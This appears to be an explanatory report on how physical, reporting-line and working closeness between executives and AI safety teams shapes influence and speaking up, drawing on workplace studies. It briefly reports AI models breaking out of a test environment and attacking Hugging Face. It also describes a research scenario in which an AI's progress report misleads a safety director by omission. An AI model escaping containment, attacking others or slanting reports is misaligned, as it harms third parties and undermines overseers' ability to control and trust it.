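# How closeness between senior executives and AI safety teams affects the teams' influence and the reporting of safety concerns

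## What closeness means and where AI developers place their safety staff

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them or release them to the public. The leading ones employ safety teams, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's models. Senior executives, rather than safety teams, usually make the final decisions about which models the company trains, how much computing power each project gets and when a model goes on sale. These executives are the chief executive and the people who report to the chief executive, including the heads of research and product. A safety team that finds a problem therefore has to bring it to one of them early enough to affect these decisions.

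How easily a team can do this depends partly on how close it is to those executives. Companies have some control over that closeness because they assign desks, draw organisation charts and decide when safety staff join a project. These choices may also affect whether employees report bad news at all. They may affect safety staff's independence too, meaning their ability to reach and state unwelcome findings without the people they assess controlling their pay, jobs or access.

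### The parts of a frontier developer

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually separate research from product. Research staff design and train the models, and product staff turn them into services for customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its robotics group this way in November 2026. Robotics research went to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, while applied robotics and hardware went to the organisation under the company's president, Greg Brockman. At a company with this split, a safety team may have to convince both the executive whose staff built the model and the executive whose staff are waiting to sell it.

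Safety work covers several different jobs. Alignment generally means making AI systems act as their developer intends. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) treats it as one part of a wider field, the development of systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. The paper sorts 80 papers in that field that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways to train a model using human judgements of its answers. Another 24% dealt with interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand. Robustness, or good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, accounted for 13%, and tests for dangerous capabilities for 11%.

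These figures are shares of published papers, and companies have reasons to keep some safety research private, so the figures do not measure how safety staff spend their time. They are still relevant to closeness. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made models more useful, and Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable. Someone who does that work is almost by definition closely involved in model training, while someone who tests finished models for dangerous abilities need not meet the people who trained them until the tests begin.

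Many developers have a separate group that tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI created one in 2023, called Preparedness, to assess catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and increasingly autonomous models, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). The company's Preparedness Framework sets the thresholds for these tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post about its GPT-6 Astra model, explains that a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's testers combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments to decide how to classify Astra.

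The board of directors is above all of these groups and oversees the chief executive. A board may also have a safety committee, a smaller group of directors who review safety matters. The committee's powers vary by company. The Information's OpenAI org chart (2026), last updated in July, lists eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a company of roughly 4,500 employees.

### Three kinds of closeness

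Physical proximity is how near people's workplaces are, such as whether they share a room, floor, building or city. The reporting line is the chain of managers between a person and the chief executive or board. Working proximity is how early and how often safety staff take part in the work they assess. People tend to treat the three as the same thing ("she's close to the CEO"), and they may well coincide in a company of thirty, but they diverge in a larger one.

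In an invented example, a team of six testers sits on the chief executive's floor, and he walks past their desks to get his coffee. But the team's leader is four levels below him on the organisation chart. She reports to him through the head of safety, a vice-president of research and the chief research officer. The team gets each new model two weeks before launch.

Suppose that in the first of those weeks the testers find that a model gives real help with a serious cyberattack. The leader can tell the chief executive that morning. But training ended some time ago, and retraining the model to remove the ability could take months, so the company can only add a filter, delay the launch or accept the risk. By raising the problem over coffee, she has also bypassed three managers, one of whom writes her appraisal.

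If the same team moved to another city but joined the planning of each training run from the first day, it would lose the conversations over coffee but gain the chance to change the training data while changes are still easy to make. If the team instead stayed where it is and its leader reported directly to the chief executive, but the two-week window remained, she would have regular meetings with the chief executive but little to discuss except the launch date. A company that wants to "bring safety closer" has to decide which kind of closeness it means, because each one fixes a different problem.

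A reporting line can grow longer without anyone changing where they sit. In March 2026, Altman told OpenAI staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, The Information reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model*. People can also work closely together without a public reporting line between them. Aleksander Madry, who once led Preparedness, left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced in October that he would return to work on safety alongside the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Infobae noted that neither man stated Madry's formal post in his announcement.

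Working proximity can be one-sided, as OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators illustrate. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo was to have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They were to see selected unreleased models, saved copies of models from partway through training, training data and the systems that monitor the models' behaviour, which would give them a much earlier view than a test just before launch can.

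The assessors had narrower access to people. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on a pre-approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find blind spots. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. For now, even assessors who know a good deal about a model's training may know little about the concerns of the people who trained it.

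### Attention, influence, speaking up and escalation

Closeness is valuable only for its effects, which also tend to be lumped together under one word. Attention is the limited time and thought that executives give to an issue. Influence is a change in a decision or in resources that would not have happened without the safety team. Speaking up, which researchers call employee voice, means telling someone with the power to act about a problem or a disagreement. Escalation means passing a concern to a higher level because the level below cannot or will not settle it.

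A safety team can have an executive's attention without having influence. The executive might read every safety report carefully and still launch every model on the planned date. A team can also have influence without the executive's attention. If a company has a standing rule that no model above some threshold ships without extra safeguards, a test result can change a release even while the chief executive is working on something else.

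Influence is also the hardest of the four to observe, because it depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For example, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and launch while it strengthened and tested its protections, but outsiders can't tell whether its safety staff caused the delay. Executives may have slowed down because of the staff's test results. Or they might have done so anyway, since the public had learned in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's openly shared AI software. As The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the model.

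Speaking up and escalation can even move in opposite directions. An engineer who tells her manager about a flaw, and whose manager fixes it, has spoken up, and nobody has escalated anything. So a year with few escalations may mean that managers settle problems early, or it may mean that staff keep quiet. The count alone cannot tell a board which. Physical proximity muddies it further, since an engineer who sits near the chief executive can mention a problem in passing, and the formal channel then carries less traffic although more news gets through. (She may also find it harder to contradict someone she sees every day.)

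Taking part in the work does not guarantee any effect on it either. David Robinson led the drafting of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, and he resigned in October 2026 after more than three years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic, he called its safety culture broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he felt that he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast. This is one former employee's account, and an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company continues to strengthen its safety practices. If Robinson is right, though, the obstacle was the company's pace, and working more closely with Altman would not have slowed it.

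### Who leads safety, and to whom they report

The table gives the position in late 2026. An entry of "not checked" leaves open whether the company has made the fact public.

| Developer | Who leads safety | To whom that person reports | City where the safety lead works | City where the chief executive works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, head of safety (August 2026) | Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety (July 2026) | not checked | not checked |
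| Anthropic | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Google DeepMind | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |
| Meta | not checked | not checked | not checked | not checked |

Jain became OpenAI's interim head of safety systems in July 2026, when the company put safety and research under one leader, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). By 18 August, a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", without the "interim". The spokesperson also told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement report to her. The spokesperson was responding to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, which the company denies.

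Glaese in turn reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint. A newsletter is weaker evidence than a company document, but the claim fits with the fact that Chen announced the change to staff. If it is correct, at least two managers stand between the head of safety and Altman, and both are also responsible for research. Glaese's double role was visible at Astra's launch in September. She told reporters that OpenAI had taken care to keep the model within the bounds of what users intend, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described her only as a research vice-president.

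A single name in a table also makes the arrangement look tidier than it is. Madry works on safety with the chief scientist, outside any reporting line that OpenAI has described publicly. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness until the summer, now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Such entries also go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and the chief futurist all left within a short period that summer.

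### Direct and borrowed evidence

There is little direct evidence on closeness at AI developers. Much of it consists of memos that reached journalists, statements by company spokespeople, executives' posts and the accounts of people who have left. Nearly all of these sources have a stake in how events are portrayed. They also cover reporting lines more than seating, because a change of boss is more newsworthy. Even where the facts are clear, the causes are hard to separate. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI changed its head of safety and its safety reporting line, dealt with the attack on Hugging Face, lost several senior executives and prepared to sell shares to the public. If its safety staff gained or lost influence in those months, comparing their influence before and after would not show which of these changes was responsible.

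For most questions, the better measurements come from organisations other than AI developers. Researchers have studied how contact between colleagues changes with the distance between their desks, how specialists without formal authority persuade their superiors, and when employees give their boss unwelcome news. Auditors and safety officers in older industries have long had to balance access against independence, and there are records of government advisers competing for a leader's time.

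Some of these findings apply to AI companies better than others. Findings about how often people meet should apply with few changes, because AI companies also work in offices. Findings about who speaks up need more care, since they depend on what an employee stands to lose. Findings about influence need the most care, because they depend on what the decision-makers want and how quickly they have to choose. A minister's scientific adviser may also have to deliver unwelcome news before a deadline, but she does not own shares in her employer, as safety staff at an AI company may.

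## How distance changes contact and executive attention

Physical proximity affects an executive's decisions by changing whom the executive meets and what gets their attention. People who work near each other have more unplanned meetings, and in some of them an executive hears news earlier, and in a rougher form, than in a written report. How much attention the executive gives that news depends partly on what else they have to deal with that day. Researchers have measured fairly well how distance changes contact, but they know much less about how contact affects attention, partly because companies rarely assign desks on the executive floor at random.

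### How often people talk

Thomas Allen, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known measurement of how distance affects contact by asking staff at research and development organisations whom they talked to in order to get their work done. He found, in results published in 1977, that the chance of two people communicating fell steeply as the distance between them grew, then levelled off. People 30 metres apart were almost as unlikely to communicate as people 250 kilometres apart, according to a summary of his work in *Predicting Technical Communication in Product Development Organizations* (Morelli, Eppinger and Gulati, 1995).

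Three decades later Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, described the decline as an inverse square. Doubling the distance between two desks would cut the chance of regular communication to a quarter, and moving a colleague from 5 metres away to 30 metres away would cut it to one thirty-sixth. The rule can't hold at every distance, because Allen's earlier curve flattens out above zero, but it shows how much of the loss happens within a single floor. An AI developer may add very little everyday contact between its safety team and executives by moving the team from another city to the far wing of headquarters, and much more by moving it from the far wing to the next row of desks.

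Allen and colleagues point out that even people who sit close together are unlikely to communicate regularly if they have no other relationship. Allen had also found that people with an organisational bond communicated more with each other.

The work itself creates some of that contact. Morelli and colleagues followed a team developing an electrical connector for computer boards, with about 25 core members and colleagues spread over five locations. At the start of the project, they asked the team what information each task would need and where it would come from, and used the answers to predict who would have to talk to whom. They then used a questionnaire once a week, on a randomly chosen day, to record who had talked to whom. They had predicted 43 of the 81 pairs who communicated, and 81% of the links when counting only the talk needed to coordinate tasks.

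This was a single project, but it helps to separate physical proximity from working proximity. If the plan for a training run requires test results from the safety team, research staff will probably contact the team wherever it sits. Sitting nearby mainly adds unplanned conversations, including those about problems that nobody foresaw.

### Whether messaging replaces the desk

Allen collected his data before most offices had e-mail. Distance may matter less now that colleagues can message each other from anywhere. Software engineers are a good group to test this on because they do most of their work on screens.

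In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied engineers at a large American online retailer between 2019 and 2024. Colleagues there must review an engineer's code before it goes live, and they leave written comments online. Some teams sat together in one headquarters building. Others were split between two headquarters buildings about ten minutes' walk apart, often because no desk near the team was free when someone new joined.

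While the offices were open, engineers on single-building teams received 23.9% more comments on each program than engineers on two-building teams. This gap could reflect other differences between the teams, but it shrank after the pandemic closed the offices in 2020 and sent everyone home, as expected if sitting together had produced the extra comments. The decrease was equal to 18.3% of the comments, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, which makes it less likely that single-building teams simply had projects that called for more review.

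All of these comments were online, and engineers who lost the chance to talk in person also wrote fewer of them. Follow-up questions explain part of this. While the offices were open, engineers on single-building teams asked 48.4% more of them, and that difference disappeared after the closures. Emanuel and colleagues think that meeting face to face makes people more comfortable asking for help online. If that also holds between safety staff and executives, a shared messaging system would not replace working on the same floor, because people who rarely meet would use it less.

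Engineers whose teams were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart received no more feedback than those with teammates in other parts of the country, which fits the flat part of Allen's curve. Teammates in the same building also exchanged 14.5% less feedback with each other when even one member of their team was in another building. The company informally tended to hold a whole meeting by video if one person could not attend in person, so everyone lost some face-to-face time. A developer that seats half of its safety team next to the chief executive and the other half elsewhere might therefore weaken contact within the team.

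These numbers may not apply to executives. The engineers were teammates who shared projects and met every day, whereas a chief executive and a safety tester may share very little work. The effect was strongest among engineers who were young or new to the company, and Emanuel and colleagues could detect no effect on feedback among those who were neither. A veteran head of safety and a chief executive are more like that last group than like a new graduate and her mentor. But the study measured comments on code, which an experienced engineer may not need, whereas an experienced executive may still need news about a model.

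Assigning people nearby desks also does little to increase contact when they are often away from the office. After the company asked engineers to come in three days a week, they came in for an average of 1.9 days. Even engineers whose teammates all belonged to the same office worked near only 27% of their teammates on a typical day. An executive who spends half the week visiting investors and customers can be near the safety team for at most the other half.

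### A natural experiment in a police control room

The Greater Manchester Police provided an even better test, because a computer decided which colleagues worked together on each case. In *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations*, Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2020) examined nearly one million incidents that the public reported by phone between November 2009 and December 2011. For each incident, a call handler typed a description into the computer system, and a radio operator then read it and sent an officer.

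Handlers and operators worked in four rooms in different parts of the city. The computer gave each call to the next free handler in any of the rooms, while the incident's location determined the operator. In about a quarter of cases, the two happened to be in the same room, so the operator could walk over and ask what the description meant. Otherwise, the operator could still send the handler an electronic message.

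When a handler and an operator shared a room, the police reached the scene about 2% faster, or roughly 24 seconds sooner for the median incident, which took 20 minutes. The effect was stronger when their desks were close together. In January 2012 the force moved all the handlers to one site and the operators to two others, and pairs who had once shared a room lost their advantage. This separation made responses to violent crime an estimated 8% slower, or about a minute at the median.

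The study can't show which feature of face-to-face conversation helped. It might have been the speed of question and answer, hearing a colleague's voice or seeing them, and Battiston and colleagues acknowledge that phone calls might have had a similar effect. This matters for an AI developer with offices in several cities because calls cost much less than moving a team.

In their mathematical model of the control room, contact helps most when the operator has little spare capacity. Without help, the delay at the operator's desk is 1/*s*, where *s* is the operator's spare capacity. With help it falls to 1/(*s* + *πx*), where *x* is the effort the handler puts into communicating and *π* is how much each unit of effort helps. If *πx* is 1, the delay falls from 1 to 0.5 for an overloaded operator with a spare capacity of 1, but only from 0.25 to 0.2 for an operator with a spare capacity of 4.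 The same help therefore reduces the overloaded operator's delay by ten times as much.

The police data broadly fit the model. Sharing a room made more difference when the operator had suddenly become busy, and less when handlers were busy. This is awkward for safety teams because, in the week before a launch, an executive has the least time to read a long test report and would gain most from a short explanation, but the people who ran the tests are probably at their busiest too.

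### What contact costs

Conversation takes time from both people. In Manchester, handlers who shared a room with the operator spent 2.5% longer unavailable for new calls after recording an incident. The average handler was unavailable for a little over a minute, so the extra time was less than two seconds per incident. Help reached the operator's caller sooner, but someone else waiting in the queue had their call answered slightly later.

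The downside of sitting together was larger for the software engineers. Before the offices closed, senior engineers on single-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main code than senior engineers on two-building teams. The typical engineer wrote about two a month. The gap closed when everyone began working from home. Emanuel and colleagues attribute the gap to the time that senior staff spend helping others. That help had a later benefit, because engineers who had sat with their teammates before the closures were less likely to introduce serious bugs afterwards.

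If the same happens on an executive floor, the most experienced safety staff may lose the most time, since executives will have the most to ask them. Spending an hour explaining a result to the head of product leaves them an hour less to check the next one. The explanation may be worth the time, but a company that counts only finished tests will record that hour as a loss.

Incentives also affected whether handlers used the shared room to help operators. Supervisors judged handlers partly on how little time they were unavailable for calls. Handlers gave operators less help in the month of their own performance review, and more just after a pay upgrade, when they had less need to impress their supervisors. Battiston and colleagues conclude that career incentives determine how much help people are willing to give. So a safety researcher whose employer rewards only published papers might not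 take time to talk to the head of product, even if they sit near each other.

### From contact to attention

None of these studies measured what executives think about. An executive who hears about a problem can forget it the next day, when a large customer threatens to leave.

In 1997, the management scholar William Ocasio proposed an influential theory called the attention-based view of the firm. He argued that what a company does depends on which issues its decision-makers focus on, and that their focus depends on the situation they are in at the time. The company's rules, resources and relationships shape those situations by determining which people meet, through which channels and about what. Executives may therefore respond differently to a result about cyberattacks at a launch meeting, where everyone is thinking about the launch date, than at a security review.

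On this view, sitting near an executive is one of many ways for a safety team to reach them. A standing weekly meeting may do more for the team, because the executive has set aside the time and expects to hear about risk. Sitting nearby is more useful for news that doesn't fit any meeting's agenda or can't wait for the next one.

People can also work to overcome the handicap of distance. In 2008, Cyril Bouquet and Julian Birkinshaw studied how the foreign subsidiaries of multinational companies win attention from headquarters. They distinguished a subsidiary's weight, which comes from the importance of its market and its position in the company, from its voice, which is what its managers do to get noticed. Both helped explain how much attention a subsidiary received, so a distant unit did not depend on its size alone. A safety team in another city is in a similar position, but unlike most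 subsidiaries, it has no sales to show headquarters.

Other researchers have studied decisions, which are easier to observe than thoughts. Augustin Landier, Vinay Nair and Julie Wulf reported in 2009 that American companies were less likely to dismiss employees in divisions close to headquarters, and tended to sell divisions in other states before those in their own. Executives may know more about nearby divisions, including things that are hard to put in a report. They may also find it harder to dismiss people they and their neighbours meet in town. The researchers found signs of both, but companies may put the divisions they value most near headquarters, which could also explain the pattern.

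A 2013 study by Xavier Giroud looked at new airline routes, which can shorten the trip between a company's headquarters and a factory even though neither has moved. He found that companies then invested more in the factories that became easier to reach, and that those factories became more productive. This is some of the best evidence that executives' access to a site can change where companies invest.

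A safety team might not get the same benefit. A factory manager and the head office both want the factory to do well, so better information tends to help them both. A safety team may report a problem that stops a launch. Easier access would let an executive learn about the problem sooner, but the executive might respond by funding more tests, delaying the model or visiting less often.

### Google Brain and Facebook in 2018

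In the most relevant example from an AI company, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a floor in 2018 with Google Brain, the company's AI research lab (Metz, *Why artificial intelligence researchers at Google have desks next to boss*). A year earlier the lab had worked in a small building on the other side of the campus. Facebook had also put its AI researchers, for a time, next to the conference room where its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held his meetings. Both groups were capability researchers, whose main job was to make AI systems do more, rather than safety teams.

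The desks may have brought the researchers attention. An example from a smaller company in the same report, which the Las Vegas Sun carried in full, gives this some support. Patrick Byrne, then chief executive of the online retailer Overstock, walked past his small research team every time he left his office. He heard what the engineers were excited about without the pressure of a formal presentation. Judd Bagley, who had worked in the group, said it was "undeniable that proximity sparked conversation".

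But Zuckerberg may have become interested in a team's work before the team moved near him. Facebook's advertising group traditionally sat far from him. Key members moved next to him after the company went public and began a big push for revenue, according to Antonio García Martínez, who wrote a book about his time there. Facebook's virtual-reality team also sat near Zuckerberg for a while, and by 2018 AI had replaced virtual reality as the industry's favourite topic. Facebook said its virtual-reality and AI teams both later moved away because they had grown too large.

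The advertising case fits the view that executives seat teams nearby because they are already interested in their work, since revenue became a priority before the move. Google was likewise already making large bets on AI when Brain changed buildings. Sitting closer may still have increased the executives' attention, but none of these accounts compares how much time Pichai or Zuckerberg gave the researchers before and after the moves, or what either man would have decided if the teams had not moved. To test this, a researcher would need to study teams that moved for reasons unrelated to the executive's interest. The shortage of free desks at the online retailer came close to this, as would a lottery for seats like those some legislatures hold.

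If sitting near executives makes them pay more attention to a team, a board worried about an uninterested chief executive could achieve something by moving the safety team near the chief executive's office. If executives instead seat the teams they already care about nearby, the same move would probably lead to friendly contact but few changed decisions. The evidence from engineers and police staff makes it plausible that the move would increase conversation, at least if the team and the chief executive had shared work to discuss. The 2018 accounts give little reason to expect that conversation alone would change the chief executive's priorities.

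Seating some staff near the chief executive also affects those who sit farther away. García Martínez said that status at Facebook depended on how close someone's desk was to Zuckerberg's, and that other groups resented those who sat near him. A safety team needs help from research and product staff to find problems early, and resentment could lead them to work less closely with the team.

People who do have such a seat may come under pressure. Kevin Quennesson, who had run an AI team at Twitter, warned that companies might push researchers too hard for results when the outcome of the work was uncertain. Bagley said that so much casual conversation with the chief executive sometimes made it hard to tell formal direction from informal brainstorming. This confusion could be serious in safety testing. If the chief executive wonders aloud whether a test is worth another week's delay, the tester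 may take the remark as an instruction to stop.

### When an AI system writes the summary

Executives have long learned about most work from summaries. Managers usually write these, and executives can ask the managers what they left out. As AI systems run and report on more of a developer's experiments, they may write more of the summaries.

In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) describe an invented scenario in which a director of safety research cuts a promising project because an AI model's progress report omits that the project's main problem can be fixed. None of the eight experts they surveyed ranked this scenario as the most dangerous of the five in the survey. The survey is too small to provide much evidence about how likely such a case is.

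The scenario involves a misaligned system, but a summary by a well-behaved one could have a similar effect. Any summary omits most of what happened, and a reader who relies on it alone cannot tell what is missing. The risk probably grows as the system builds a record of accuracy, because a director who has found fifty reports accurate has less reason to check the next one. Levy and colleagues suggest that several AI models could check each other's work, which might catch some omissions.

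Regular contact with the researchers would give the director another source of information. Hospital executives tour the wards for a similar reason, to get an account that has not passed through several layers of reporting. In the invented case, someone who had worked on the project might have mentioned over lunch that the problem looked fixable. But that person would need to know the details of the experiments, and if AI systems had run most of them, a researcher at the next desk might have read only the same report as the director.

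## How safety staff gain influence without formal authority

Safety staff who cannot order a delay have to get an executive's attention and then give the executive a reason to change the plan, or find someone else who will change it. In technology companies and banks, people in this position have relied on tools that managers wanted to use, allies in product teams, control of a step every product had to pass, and skills the company could not easily replace.

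Much of the evidence comes from interviews with ethics and "responsible AI" staff between 2019 and the early 2020s, so it is partly out of date. These staff often worked on problems such as algorithms that treat some groups unfairly. They rarely looked for catastrophic risks, and few had written thresholds to cite. But like safety teams at frontier developers now, they depended on product managers who had launch dates to meet.

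### Agreement without change

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. The ethics workers described their colleagues in product teams as largely agreeable, and one said that everyone she approached was happy to help. But product teams often did not carry out the ethics workers' recommendations.

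The workers mainly blamed a lack of support from leadership. A former engineer said that when an ethical problem got in the way of someone's launch, sometimes no vice-president would back his team. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up. But academics had repeatedly criticised the company in public for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers then contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

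Ali and colleagues explain this with decoupling, a concept from organisational sociology. In one form, a company adopts a policy and its staff ignore it. An AI developer would be doing this if it promised to test every model for dangerous capabilities but skipped some of the tests. In another form, the staff follow the policy, but doing so does little to achieve its purpose. A developer would be doing this if it ran all the tests but launched every model on schedule regardless of the results. This second form is harder to spot from outside because the company has kept its promise.

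The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk.

Staff can work closely with others and still lack influence. At a workshop in 2024, the Stanford researcher Melissa Valentine described data scientists who worked closely with the users of their system but had less power than others in their team. They had to compromise on methods of analysis they thought important, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

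### Allies and persuasion

Without formal authority, the ethics workers relied on working relationships. Before presenting results, one of them, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, asked around to find out whether anyone on the product team had unusual influence. He then worked with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to make sure the right people attended. Another, Kate, picked up each team's jargon, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and offered to help the team make a better product.

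Kate's approach works when making a product safer also makes it better for customers, such as when a system fails for some of them and the team fixes it. It is less useful for restricting dangerous capabilities. A model that gives correct, detailed help with a cyberattack is working well from the customer's point of view, so a tester can't honestly describe restricting it as an improvement for that customer. She would have to appeal to something else the product team cares about, such as the company's reputation or legal position.

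*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, above all from damaging press coverage. Some interviewees raised hypothetical questions in meetings, such as what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and passed them to key people in the company to build support. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards.

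More than half of the interviewees worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 of the 26 did so voluntarily, outside their official jobs. Several said that their seniority made colleagues listen to their concerns. A company loses this kind of influence when the person who has it leaves.

Reorganisations can also destroy this influence. An intern who spoke to Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics workers who had spent months winning over a product manager might have to start again with the next one. A safety team whose influence rests on personal ties should expect to lose some of it whenever the company reorganises, even if the team stays intact.

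Safety staff who rely on persuasion also have to contend with what people in the company already believe. Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied the staff responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies in 2019 and identified three beliefs that worked against these staff: that technology can solve social problems, that the most able people rise to the top, and that the market is the best judge of a product. An executive who holds all three may sincerely welcome an ethics team and still see little reason to let it overrule the engineers or delay a sale. Widder and colleagues surveyed and interviewed software engineers about their ethical concerns, and reported in 2023 that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve these concerns. They suggested that engineers needed more collective power as well as more help recognising problems.

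### Agreeing in advance what counts as a problem

Ethics staff also struggled to prove that a problem was serious enough to act on. The intern with three bosses worked for a company that made money by keeping people on its platform. His job was to find evidence that the platform caused harm in the real world, and that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong during his time there. Because the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted a change, the company went on as before.

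Even willing engineers wanted a numerical target. When one ethics worker recommended software for checking whether a model worked equally well for different groups, the engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%. He often had no answer, because neither the law nor the company had set a target. Someone had once told Dave that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to include fairness in the company's "North Star" metrics, the few figures it uses to judge its success.

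Safety teams at frontier developers are better placed in this respect. Before anyone has seen the results, a threshold like OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity commits executives to treating a certain finding as serious. Staff can then concentrate on whether the model has crossed it, which they are qualified to judge. But thresholds only cover the dangers their writers anticipated, so for anything else the team is back in the intern's position.

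### Control of a required step

Ethics workers had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because product teams could still act on their suggestions. Many teams consulted them only after training a model and shortly before its launch, when any serious suggestion risked delaying it. Gabriel, an ethics worker, thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if teams came to ethics review sooner.

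A few of the companies required product teams to complete an impact assessment at the start of development. If it showed a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Without such a requirement, the safety team has to persuade product managers to involve it, because they can ignore it and still launch on time. The requirement makes managers depend on the team, which gives them a reason to find out early what it will want.

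In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference, several groups of participants called for a veto that would let people at many levels stop an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them. The veto holders would range from individual employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees, investors and board members. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, so their support is weak evidence of whether executives would accept a veto. A veto held by so many people would also make it hard to release anything controversial, and executives might respond by giving the holders less information.

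A review that only produces advice is much weaker. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed algorithm auditors and reported in 2022 that 80% had made recommendations that the organisation did not implement. That figure is the share of auditors who had this happen at least once, not the share of recommendations that organisations ignored. It still shows that an organisation can commission and receive an audit without changing anything.

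Managers can also get around a required step by describing a product so that it does not count as sensitive. So even a safety team that controls the step needs allies who will tell it what the product really does.

### How risk managers in one bank became influential

*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) examines how risk managers' tools turn into influence at two UK-based banks. The researchers, who call the banks Saxon and Anglo, followed the managers for five years. The two risk groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was hardly visible outside its own areas of expertise.

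Saxon's risk managers began by looking for important issues inside and outside the bank on which they might have something useful to say, rather than waiting for managers to bring them questions. They then built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that carried their expertise to people they might never meet. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), the researchers' longer academic account, argues that earlier work concentrated on formal structures and personal connections and neglected this toolmaking.

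The risk managers also involved the people who would use the tools. *Do they look to you?* (2013), a blog post that summarises the research, describes a risk group that gave divisional managers early versions of its templates for scenario planning (working through several possible futures). The managers discussed the templates with their senior staff, sent back comments and could see their own influence on the final versions. At Saxon, the risk group took in such comments but kept control of the design. It also made sure that managers could understand the results. The blog post mentions a chief risk officer who took great care to remove the jargon from a quarterly report that drew on complex risk models.

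CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes a bank where the chief risk director introduced scenario planning and an "Early Warning System" that set out the bank's view of coming risks. Executives began to use these tools to frame important debates, including the quarterly reviews at which they judged the heads of divisions. A divisional head whose performance review draws on the risk group's figures has a strong reason to read them and to call the group before the review without being asked.

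Mikes and colleagues name four skills: finding issues, building tools, involving managers and explaining results. Anglo's group was good at only some of these. They believe two can be enough, depending on the organisation's strategy and needs. Their comparison covers only two banks, so it cannot show which skill mattered most. Saxon's executives may also have been more interested in risk than Anglo's from the start, in which case the tools were partly a result of the group's influence.

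Safety staff may need more than better measurement to gain influence. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes drew on two case studies and 53 further interviews at five other banks. Some risk groups focused on measuring risk, while others gave top management scenarios and expert opinions about emerging dangers. The second approach may suit some of AI safety teams' work, because nobody has good statistics on disasters that have not happened yet.

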